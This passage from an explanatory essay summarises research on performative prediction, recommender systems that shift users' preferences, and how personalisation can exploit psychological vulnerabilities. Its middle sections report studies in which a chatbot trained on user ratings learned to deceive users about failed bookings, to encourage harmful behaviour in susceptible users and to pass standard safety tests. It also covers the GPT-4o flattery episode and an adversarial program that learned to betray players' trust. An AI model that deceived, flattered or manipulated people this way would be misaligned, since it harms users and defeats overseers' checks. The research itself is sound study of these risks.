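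Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but their formulas apply equally well to a video site. Suppose half the viewers are inclined to watch a certain programme and half are not. Without the site's influence, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would watch. The site displays the programme more prominently to viewers it predicts are more likely to watch, and for every ten points a prediction is above or below 50%, the true chance of watching rises or falls by two points.

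The site starts by predicting that 70% of the keen viewers will watch, and the prominent display brings the actual share to 74%. After retraining, it predicts 74%, and 74.8% watch. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the outcome both settle at the stable point of 75%. The table gives the figures for the keen group, and the reluctant group's figures mirror them.

| Model | Predicted chance | True chance | Average squared error |
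|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the site had any influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the keen group's chance by almost seven percentage points and still has the smallest error. Part of the error comes from the gap between the predicted and true chances, and the rest is the remaining uncertainty, p × (1 − p), as in the auction example. Exaggerating widens the gap, which adds about 0.004 to the error, but it also makes viewers more predictable by pushing them further from even odds, which removes almost 0.009 of uncertainty.

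In general, if a group leans away from 50% by μ and predictions influence it with strength ε, the stable model differs from 50% by μ / (1 − ε) and the optimal model by μ / (1 − 2ε). In the example, μ and ε are both 0.2. If ε is zero, people ignore the predictions and the two models are the same.

A firm won't usually reach the optimal model by routine retraining. Engineers who deployed it would see that 76.7% of the keen group watched, conclude that the predicted 83.3% was too high, and retrain until the prediction returned to 75%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that an optimal model need not be the best fit for the behaviour it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data a firm collects there never contradict its model.

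Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss curves steeply enough and behaviour doesn't respond too sharply to the model, retraining converges on a stable point near the optimum, so a firm loses little by staying there. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that outside those conditions the two points can be far apart. To find the optimum, a firm would have to deploy different models and compare the results, as platforms already do in A/B tests.

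### Does intervention give the best predictions?

Zuboff holds that a firm can forecast an action most reliably when it has helped to cause it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk in a way that lets us test this:

Performative risk = error on present behaviour + change in error because behaviour shifts

They call reducing the first term "learning" and reducing the second "steering". Zuboff is right to the extent that a firm that takes both into account can never do worse than one that only learns, because the optimal model is by definition the best available.

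Influence doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose the viewers in the example were contrary, so that each ten points of prediction moved them two points the other way. The smallest error the site could achieve would then be 0.221, higher than the 0.210 it could achieve if viewers ignored its predictions.

Steering for accuracy can also cost a firm money. The most accurate model in the example raises viewing among the keen group to 76.7% and cuts it among the reluctant group to 23.3%, but a site that sells advertising would rather raise both. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) notes that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective, so we can replace accuracy with revenue. The firm then has a reason to steer people towards whatever pays, even where that makes them harder to predict, as it did with the rare clicks in the auction example.

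### How much power a platform has

The gain from steering also depends on how far people respond. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by any action open to it:

P = maximum over actions f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

In this formula, z(u) is the user's actual data, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. The investigator chooses the distance, dist, to suit the question, and E averages over chance. Suppose the most influential change a video site could make to its ranking would alter three people's daily viewing of political videos by 10, 0 and 20 minutes. Its power over them is then the average, 10 minutes. Increases and decreases count alike, whether or not people welcome them.

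Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering. If P is the firm's performative power and L measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data, ordinary learning comes within 4LP of the lowest performative risk. They compare a firm with no performative power to a seller who has to accept the market price.

They also modelled how power varies in a simple market. A monopolist that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, alternatives outside the market reduce it, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services brings it to zero. This supports Doctorow's view, against Zuboff's, that competition would restrain the platforms. But the people in the model know the rules, weigh the cost of adapting to them, and move at once to whichever firm treats them better. They are more like video makers adjusting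 to a ranking system than viewers who don't notice a feed's influence on them.

An outsider can measure performative power without access to a firm's software, because the effect of any single action sets a lower limit on it. To do this for internet search, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that altered their everyday search results. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, and people in an early trial showed no sign of noticing. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the team collected about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

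Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. When it was moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Relevance still had some effect, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the results that replaced it.

The team designed the study with a competition case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for pushing rival price-comparison services down the page and displaying its own in prominent boxes, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. On the small share of searches that brought up a shopping box, moving the top result down one place, together with the boxes and advertisements, reduced its clicks by 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply that figure to a hypothetical rival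 site that gets 80% of its search visits through Google, 70% of those while it ranks in the top two. Assuming a somewhat smaller effect in second place, they estimate that Google could sway about 30% of the site's traffic.

This is a large causal effect on real people, which few studies of steering have found. But the extension moved results at random, without using any information about the person searching, so the experiment didn't measure how much more a search engine could steer people by personalising the order. Much of a search engine's power evidently comes from controlling the first place on the page, as Doctorow argued. The experiment also measured clicks by people who were already looking for something, and those clicks are easier to redirect than settled opinions or large purchases.

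### Shifting preferences without meaning to

A reinforcement learning system that adds up rewards over many steps can learn to give up clicks now to gain more later, unlike a model that only predicts the next click. Suppose a reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing this reader 30 left-wing articles would produce 12 clicks on average. But suppose that seeing ten right-wing articles first would harden the reader's views so much that they then clicked on 75% of left-wing ones. Those ten articles would produce one click and the next 20, all left-wing, would produce 15, for a total of 16. A system trained to maximise total clicks will adopt this plan if it comes across it, even though no engineer asked it to make the reader more partisan.

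Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation much like this. Their recommender chose 30 articles in a row from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources for one of five artificial users, who ranged from strongly left to strongly right. They trained it with Q-learning, a standard method of estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring. For every user except the centrist, the trained system followed a similar pattern. It identified the user's leaning in roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, despite their low click rate, and then it switched to articles that matched the user's hardened views.

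The researchers programmed the simulated users to become more partisan when they saw opposing articles, an assumption based on studies of social media. The simulation is good evidence that an ordinary algorithm can discover and use such an effect where one exists, but it doesn't measure how strongly real readers react.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations did not change people's preferences. The definition does not require intent, which matters because some accounts of manipulation do.

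*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system will act on such an opportunity. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. A recommender that its owners judge by accuracy could score better by predicting its users more skilfully, changing their interests, or driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" when the learning system behaves as if it weren't there, usually because training never connects an action with its later effects.

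One of their tests was a game that a system played against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the system half a point immediately but gained it a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the system to count only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated, and with the basic learning method it almost never did. With Q-learning, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, apparently because its current move usually matched its previous one, so cooperating tended to coincide with a high reward. The researchers then added an outer training loop to the basic method, which ran many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored higher because they collected the reward for their own earlier cooperation, so the outer loop kept them. In large populations cooperation often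 spread, although each copy was still learning only from its immediate reward.

Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news recommender. The outer loop made predictions more accurate, but it also caused faster and larger changes in users' interests and in which users stayed. The researchers had built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, and the outer loop made them bigger. They also tried moving the learners between different groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

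An A/B test resembles that outer loop. Engineers may train a model only on immediate clicks, but if the company keeps whichever version leaves users most active after several weeks, it can select a version that changed them. The engineers would see only that the new version did better. Krueger and colleagues didn't test a commercial platform, so this is an analogy, but it shows why a firm can't rule out steering just by checking what each model is trained on.

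In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to check whether a recommender would steer users' preferences before anyone deploys it. They use records of past behaviour to learn how preferences respond to recommendations, then estimate the changes a new recommender would cause. They compare these with "safe shifts", defined by standards such as the preferences users started with or those they would have developed from random recommendations. In simulation, a recommender penalised for straying from these standards stayed much closer to them than one that wasn't.

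It is hard to choose a standard for judging how a system has changed someone's preferences, because people's tastes also change for good reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics without any prompting. A system that held that person to their old preferences would serve them badly. Random recommendations allow for some change, but they don't give a neutral picture of how a person would have developed without the service. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They think the first is often preferable, since people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

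### What short-term signals can do

The Pinterest and X systems described earlier mostly rank items by the chance of an immediate action, so an engineer might object that real recommenders don't plan 30 articles ahead. Krueger's tests give this objection some support. The basic learning methods nearly always did not act on the long-term incentive, but Q-learning sometimes did, even when it counted only immediate rewards. The objection also doesn't apply everywhere, because Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use reinforcement learning.

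A system with no incentive to change people can still change them. The video site in the earlier example never tried to influence anyone and only retrained on its latest data. But because it acted on its predictions, the share of keen viewers who watched rose from 70% to 75%, while the share of reluctant viewers who watched fell from 30% to 25%. Users' interests also drifted in Krueger's news simulation without an outer loop. Seeing an article there always made a user more interested in its subject. The researchers based this rule on the illusory truth effect, the finding that people rate a claim as more accurate if they have met it before.

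Short-term signals also leave a lot out. A click records that something appealed to a person at that moment, but not whether they were glad of it an hour later. A feed can therefore treat outrage as a sign of interest, as the Stanford study of X found. A recommender that optimises only for immediate clicks won't show a reader ten annoying articles to get twenty clicks later, but it will keep showing annoying articles if they get clicks today.

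The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that today's feeds deliberately shape their users over months. It is weaker as evidence that feeds are harmless, and it does not apply to a system whose short-term reward is a person's approval.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Companies usually refine language models with ratings from paid workers. Ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up on a reply, are free and plentiful, and they reflect what each customer likes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model on user ratings. One language model played the chatbot, and others took the place of real users.

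The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round it held thousands of conversations, most one or two exchanges long, and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They then adjusted the model towards the first group and away from the second, and repeated the process.

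The researchers tested a chatbot in four situations. In one, users with a problem such as gambling or drinking asked for support and gave higher ratings to replies that encouraged them in it. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave lower ratings when the chatbot told them about it. The other two involved advice about a risky action and questions about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The chatbot told users that failed bookings had gone through. In one conversation, it praised a pharmacist's plan to take medicines from work and sell them to pay for lottery tickets.

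In those runs every user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with an addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, some of whom gave high ratings to encouragement of harmful behaviour while the rest preferred sensible advice. Before each conversation the chatbot received a short profile of the user, like the notes that a chatbot with memory keeps. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

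A simple calculation shows why so small a minority was enough. Suppose that encouraging a harmful plan gains a chatbot one point from a susceptible user and loses it one point with anyone else. If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, it would lose 0.96 points on average by doing this, and training would soon remove the habit. But if it can use personal information to identify the susceptible 2%, it gains the point from them and loses nothing with the other 98%, so training rewards the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues observe that training on paid raters carries less of this risk, because the model normally has no information about who will rate it.

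The profiles of susceptible users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. To check whether the chatbot relied on these descriptions, the researchers removed them, so the only remaining difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the susceptible users even faster. It was less precise when the opening information was identical and it had to rely on the conversation alone, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the rest.

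The colour test suggests that the critics may not need a premise as strong as the knowledge premise, which says that firms can predict where users are susceptible. In this experiment, the training process matched harmful replies to susceptible users through a detail that had nothing to do with psychology. A company could deploy such a system without having studied people's weak points, and without any employee knowing who was vulnerable or why.

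The researchers then tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but this reduced the harm only slightly. They also had a second model remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

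Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved its scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded the problem was solved.

How far this result applies to real chatbots depends on how realistic the simulated users were. The researchers decided how susceptible people would rate each reply, and real people may be less consistent. They say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The result also didn't depend on long-term planning. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges led to no more harm than training on one or two, probably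 because the longer training was unstable.

A few months later OpenAI had a milder problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. People soon posted examples of the chatbot praising foolish plans and agreeing with whatever they told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Users in its A/B tests had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

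Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The company did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people, though it said that the memory feature sometimes made the flattery worse. The case does confirm that an update that rewards users' approval can pass a large company's checks while making the product worse for those users. OpenAI found out quickly because the flattery was widespread and users complained in public. If the update had affected only the 2% of users least likely to object, the rest would have had no reason to complain.

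## Psychological vulnerabilities and how personalisation can exploit them

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that could identify susceptible users without any theory of human weakness. Critics of personalisation usually make the stronger claim that firms can discover a person's weaknesses and build a service around them. To test that claim, we first need to define weakness.

### Kinds of vulnerability

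A decision-making vulnerability is a feature of a person's thinking, feelings or circumstances that someone else can use to steer their choices. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, classify these vulnerabilities using distinctions from the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie. All human beings share ontological vulnerabilities, such as illness and dependence on other people, because they have bodies. Contingent vulnerabilities depend on circumstances. Some are structural and come from belonging to a group that is poorer or faces discrimination. Others are individual and come from a person's own history, personality or habits. For example, one person may be more vulnerable than another with the same income and background because they understand technology less well.

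These kinds of vulnerability can reinforce each other. Susser and colleagues note that many American communities of colour are under closer surveillance than white ones. This produces more data about the people who live in them, which makes their individual weaknesses easier to find.

Psychologists have also catalogued cognitive biases, the unreliable shortcuts people use in everyday decisions. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the examples of anchoring, where the first figure people see influences their judgement of later ones, and the bandwagon effect, where people copy what others have chosen. Most people have these biases to some degree, so a firm can exploit them without knowing anything about the individual.

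Much online influence exploits weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, although *Online Manipulation* associates that approach with television advertisements and holds that online manipulation targets the weaknesses of the individual. When Uber's drivers tried to log off, for example, the app might tell them they were $10 away from making $330. This message plays on a common preoccupation with reaching goals, so it required only general psychology. Susser and colleagues imagine a version that appears just when a driver has bills to pay, which would require facts about that driver's finances.

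The definition is also very broad. A love of jazz lets a ticket seller steer someone's choices, but few people would call it a vulnerability. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) offers a narrower definition, based on the philosopher Joel Anderson's idea that people are vulnerable to the extent that they can't prevent things that would undermine what matters to them. Consumers are vulnerable in this sense to the extent that a company can affect their decisions in ways they would not approve of on reflection and cannot stop. A jazz lover who is glad to have gone to the concert is not vulnerable by this definition, but one who keeps buying tickets they can't afford may be.

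### Is everyone vulnerable online?

European consumer law treats vulnerability as an exception. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts normally ask how a practice would affect an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed and observant. They apply a different standard when a practice is likely to distort choices only within a group made particularly vulnerable by age, infirmity or credulity.

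Helberger and colleagues argue that this division no longer works online, where all consumers are subject to what they call "digital vulnerability". They trace it to the design of digital marketplaces, the unequal relationship between buyer and seller, and the data sellers hold. A shop assistant may notice that a customer is in a hurry, but a website can record how that customer reacted to every earlier offer and change its layout accordingly.

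Vulnerabilities can be dispositional, meaning they could cause harm under the right conditions, or occurrent, meaning they have taken hold. Mackenzie and her co-authors illustrate the difference with childbirth. Every fertile woman of childbearing age is dispositionally vulnerable to life-threatening complications, but whether a particular pregnant woman is occurrently vulnerable depends on things like her health and access to medical care.

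A persuasion profile is a set of estimates of how well different techniques of influence work on one person. One customer may respond to news of what friends have bought, another to a more prominent button. Helberger and colleagues argue that a company makes its customers dispositionally vulnerable by keeping such profiles, even if it never uses them.

Policymakers have taken up the idea. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) concludes that most, if not all, consumers may increasingly experience vulnerability. But some scholars think such concepts are too broad to be useful. The legal scholar Norbert Reich wanted to keep vulnerability separate from ordinary consumer weakness, and Alyson Cole objected that a universal concept obscures the needs of particular groups. Helberger and colleagues, who cite both, reply that people can share a vulnerability and still face very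 different levels of risk.

That reply successfully defends the concept, but the concept gives little support to the knowledge premise. Nearly everyone can be swayed by something, but showing that a firm can work out what sways a particular person requires separate evidence.

### What can firms infer about a person?

In 2013 the psychologist Michal Kosinski and colleagues popularised the idea of reading character from online behaviour by predicting personal traits from people's Facebook likes. Researchers usually describe personality with the Big Five, which are scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to anxiety and low mood). Someone who wanted to exploit anxious people would want to know who scores high on neuroticism.

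Language models might suit this job because they can read everything a person has written. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested this with Facebook posts from people who had also taken a personality test. They gave four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, a user's posts and asked each model to fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as that user would. They then compared the results with the user's real scores and with the answers the models gave without any posts.

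The posts did not consistently help. The models did best with people near the middle of each scale. For people at the extremes, they often gave scores near the centre, or did well at one end and badly at the other. More text did not reliably reduce the error either. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's actual trait scores instead of posts, it could produce answers that fitted those scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. GPT-4 could evidently predict what an anxious person would say, but had difficulty identifying anxious people from their posts.

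A low average error can hide this failure. Suppose that, of 100 people rated for neuroticism on a scale from 1 to 5, 80 score 3, ten score 1.5 and ten score 4.5. A model that gives everyone a 3 will be wrong by only 0.3 points on average, but it will identify none of the ten most anxious people.

The models Di Cursi and colleagues used are several generations old, and Facebook posts may say less about a person than private messages to a chatbot. Researchers have had more success with richer data. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a project that built "digital twins", language models set up to answer as particular people, from more than 500 of each person's survey responses. The twins' accuracy score for predicting further answers was 71.7%, about 88% of the score people get when researchers compare their answers with their own earlier ones.

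This looks like close knowledge of an individual, but much of it may be knowledge of groups. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins that had full personal data with simpler versions:

| What the model had to go on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 |
| Full personal data | 0.748 |

Demographic details alone accounted for 98% of the improvement over random answers, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The full data modestly improved the models' ability to predict who would score higher or lower than others. The twins' answers also varied less than people's do. Such models do worst at the extremes, which a firm looking for unusually susceptible customers would care about most.

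Even demographic guesses can be badly wrong. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or gender, and asked a language model to infer these from the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of the clues to country and gender appeared in the first 5% of a person's history.

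Those are good scores from ordinary conversation, but the model misidentified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. The researchers found that it relied on stereotypes, such as associating technical subjects with men. It could score well overall because about two thirds of the volunteers were men and very few were over 45, and most of its mistakes involved people who didn't fit the pattern.

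### When firms don't need to guess

People often state their troubles outright. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same volunteers and found personal health information in 21% of them. They also examined the entries ChatGPT had saved to its memory. For more than 95% of these entries, they found no request to remember anything in the preceding message, but they identified requests by matching words and phrases, so they may have missed some worded differently.

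The saved entries tended to turn passing complaints into lasting traits. Someone who mentions sleeping badly before an exam might be recorded as a person with insomnia. This would both help and hinder a firm that wanted to exploit a weakness, because the record would include the weakness but not when the person felt it. Moods and needs change, so reaching someone at the right moment may matter more than choosing the right person. Facebook reportedly told advertisers in 2017 that it could detect when teenagers felt insecure, although the company called the report misleading.

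A firm can also profit from guesses that are usually wrong. Suppose 2% of a site's users have a gambling problem. The site's software correctly flags 80% of them, but also flags 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users the figures would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a gambling problem | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Does not | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |

Only 14% of the flagged users have a gambling problem, so the flag is unreliable for any one user. But problem gamblers are seven times as common in the flagged group as among users overall. A casino that advertised only to that group would reach four fifths of all problem gamblers with about a ninth of the advertisements needed to reach everyone.

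The knowledge premise is therefore weak if it means that firms understand each person's character, but much stronger if it means that they can assemble groups in which a weakness is common. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), a language-model study of personality, warns that such profiles are not reliable assessments of individuals. This unreliability should worry anyone who is judged by such a profile when dealing with a bank or employer, but it does not protect the 160 gamblers.

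### From knowing a weakness to using it

In 1999, Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued that markets would reward companies for exploiting customers' biases, a practice they called market manipulation. In an early account of how firms could use knowledge of people's vulnerabilities, the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in 2014 that digital technology let companies exploit each customer's biases separately. He called this "digital market manipulation".

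Susser and colleagues pick out two of the techniques he described. One is disclosure ratcheting, in which a firm nudges people to reveal more than they intended, then uses what they reveal to improve its next nudges. A dating app might tell users that their profile is 80% complete, then use the details they add to decide which prompt to show next. The other is means-based targeting, in which a firm chooses how to pitch a product to a person, rather than which people to pitch it to. A firm selling running shoes might use experiments such as A/B tests to choose between telling a person that the shoes are popular and telling them that only three pairs are left.

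This method needs no theory of personality, because the firm keeps whichever pitch works. But one person sees too few pitches for the firm to measure the effect of each, so it has to use evidence from similar people. A person's persuasion profile is therefore likely to be mostly a description of a group.

Karen Yeung, another legal scholar, includes this borrowing in her idea of the hypernudge. Thaler and Sunstein's nudges are usually the same for everyone and stay fixed once designed. A hypernudge changes as the person responds and as the system detects trends across the population. Susser and colleagues think this makes hypernudges much harder to resist. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about their effects, and constant adjustment could equally produce a string of pitches that people learn to ignore.

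Susser describes much the same process from the chooser's side as adaptive choice architecture, which he illustrates with a cafeteria that rearranges itself for every visitor. He also explains why visitors might not object. The philosopher Martin Heidegger observed that a skilled carpenter pays attention to the nail and stops noticing the hammer until it fails. Susser argues that people similarly stop noticing screens and apps. Designers encourage this, since a tool that keeps drawing attention to itself is annoying to use. If people don't notice the medium, he reasons, they are also unlikely to notice that someone has arranged it to influence them.

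One of his examples shows how habit can become a weakness. Uber used to show drivers a coloured map of demand and the exact extra pay on offer in each area, but in October 2015 it removed the figures and kept the colours. Drivers who had learned to follow the colours could now travel to a red area with no guarantee of what they would earn there. Uber had created the habit itself, and Calo had predicted that firms would be able "to create suckers". However, the map did not depend on information about individual drivers.

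Susser's argument that people overlook influence from tools they no longer notice is weaker than he suggests. People who have stopped noticing their phones still recognise advertisements on them and often scroll past. A hammer also isn't designed to influence where the nail goes, so a carpenter loses nothing by ignoring it. Susser's argument works best for features that people don't think of as messages, such as the order of a list.

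### An algorithm trained to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether software could by itself find and exploit weaknesses in human choice. They first recorded people playing a simple game and trained a neural network to predict their moves. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the "adversary", to steer that network towards a goal. The adversary could train against the network hundreds of thousands of times, which would have been impossible with people. Finally, they tested it on new human players recruited online.

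In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice had won. The adversary's task was to make them prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square over the game, so it could not simply make the target win more often. The researchers trained the network on 484 earlier players and tested the adversary on 157 new ones, who chose the target 70% of the time.

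In simulated games, the adversary steered players toward a target square by giving it several wins early on, until the player had settled on it. It then assigned wins to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so those wins went unseen. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square. For these players, the adversary placed a win on the other square immediately after such a try, when they had just left it.

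In another game, players had to press a key when they saw one common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. It placed more of the rare ones towards the end, when attention tends to slip. In this version, 139 players made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units and could invest any number of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to repay. When the researchers trained it to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first to win players' trust, then cut repayments sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that made random repayments. A version trained to equalise the two sides' earnings narrowed the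 gap between them, so the same method can also serve people's interests.

These are among the clearest demonstrations that a machine can learn to exploit human choice from records of behaviour alone. But the conditions strongly favoured the machine. Players had no information except what the adversary gave them, and they had little reason to care, since a smiling face was worth one cent. People choosing a loan, by contrast, can ask a friend or walk away.

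The experiments are also stronger evidence of shared weaknesses than of individual ones. In the key-pressing game, the adversary received no information about the person playing. In the other two games, it adapted to each player's moves, but it relied on a network trained on people in general. The 50% baseline in the squares game doesn't show how well a fixed schedule of wins would have worked, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from adapting to the individual.

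### When more data helps users and when it harms them

A platform that can exploit people may still earn more by helping them. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) built an economic model to find out when platforms will exploit people and when they will help them. They point out that Zuboff's critique is incomplete, because changing someone's behaviour may lead them to a better product.

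In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time from a range of good and bad ones. Bad news normally exposes a bad product sooner or later, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning they seem fine for a while. Their example is mobile games that hook players with impressive graphics and easy early wins before asking for money. Users know that glossy products exist and draw sensible conclusions from their own experience. Their one mistake is not realising that the platform can identify glossy products from how similar customers behaved.

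In a simplified version, a good product is worth $10 a month to a user and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. The user can't measure a product's worth directly and judges it by whether bad news arrives, which takes one month for an ordinary bad product. The platform charges the most the user will pay, which is $5 in the first month because the product has an even chance of being good. If the month passes without bad news, that chance rises to two thirds and the price to $6.67.

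The platform can offer two products over ten months. It knows that one is glossy and therefore bad. The other is not glossy, so it has a two-thirds chance of being good. The user can't tell them apart. The platform offers one until bad news arrives, then switches to the other.

| | Gloss lasts all ten months | Gloss lasts one month |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's income if it starts with the glossy product | $65.00 | $61.11 |
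| Platform's income if it starts with the other product | $64.44 | $66.67 |
| User's net gain if it starts with the glossy product | −$65.00 | −$7.78 |
| User's net gain if it starts with the other product | $2.22 | $0.00 |

When the gloss lasts, the platform earns more from the worthless product, because no bad news will interrupt its sales. When the gloss fades quickly, the user soon finds out if a product is worthless, and the platform earns more by starting with the one that is probably good. Two months without bad news then prove that a product is good, and its price rises to $10. A platform without the data would pick at random, so the data makes this user worse off when the gloss lasts and better off when it fades quickly.

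When the gloss lasts, the platform gains 56 cents by starting with the glossy product, while the user loses about $67. A firm could therefore do great harm for a small gain in revenue, and little of that harm would be visible in its accounts.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove both results for the full model, in which news arrives at random times and gloss fades over time. If gloss fades quickly enough, the platform's extra information raises both its profits and users' welfare. If it fades slowly enough, profits rise but users' welfare falls. The paper also shows that adding more products can make users worse off, although economists usually assume that more choice is good for consumers. This can happen when gloss lasts and users can hardly tell products apart, because a platform with more products is more likely to have a glossy one to offer.

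The platform in this model doesn't need to understand anyone's personality. It learns from similar customers which products will stay appealing for longer than their quality justifies, so group-level knowledge is enough, even if it can't identify an anxious individual. The harm depends on what users fail to understand. If they knew what the platform knew, they could treat an offer of anything other than the product they thought best as a warning. In one such outcome of the model, the platform can't use its extra information at all.

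Their theorems don't establish how long gloss lasts in real markets, which determines whether a platform helps or harms. It may fade within days for a badly made kettle but last for years for a diet supplement whose effects nobody can check. The model also has a single platform, so it leaves out rivals who might expose a bad product to win its customers, and it gives users no access to reviews or friends. Rivals, reviews and friends would tend to make gloss fade sooner, though false reviews could make it last longer.

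### Is willingness to pay a vulnerability?

In that model the user pays whatever they think the product is worth. Personalised pricing aims at something similar by using data about a customer to set the price they see. The US Federal Trade Commission studied the practice in 2025. Price tests, such as those run by Instacart, a grocery delivery company, also show different prices to different shoppers, but the prices aren't personalised if software assigns them at random, as in an A/B test. The results could later help a firm predict which shoppers will tolerate a price rise.

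Whether personalised prices hurt anyone depends on the single price the shop would otherwise charge. Suppose an item costs a shop $5, and one customer would pay up to $12 for it and another up to $9. With a single price, the shop earns the most by charging $9 and selling to both. With personalised prices, it can charge the first customer $12, leaving them $3 worse off. But if the second customer would pay only $7, the most profitable single price is $12, and that customer doesn't buy. Personalised prices would let them buy at $7, while the first customer would still pay $12.

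Willingness to pay does not fit the definition of a vulnerability well, because a shop that uses it to charge someone more has not steered their choice. A customer who is charged $12 because the shop knows they will pay it would have bought the item anyway and would still want it. Charging them more may be unfair, but it is different from getting them to want something.

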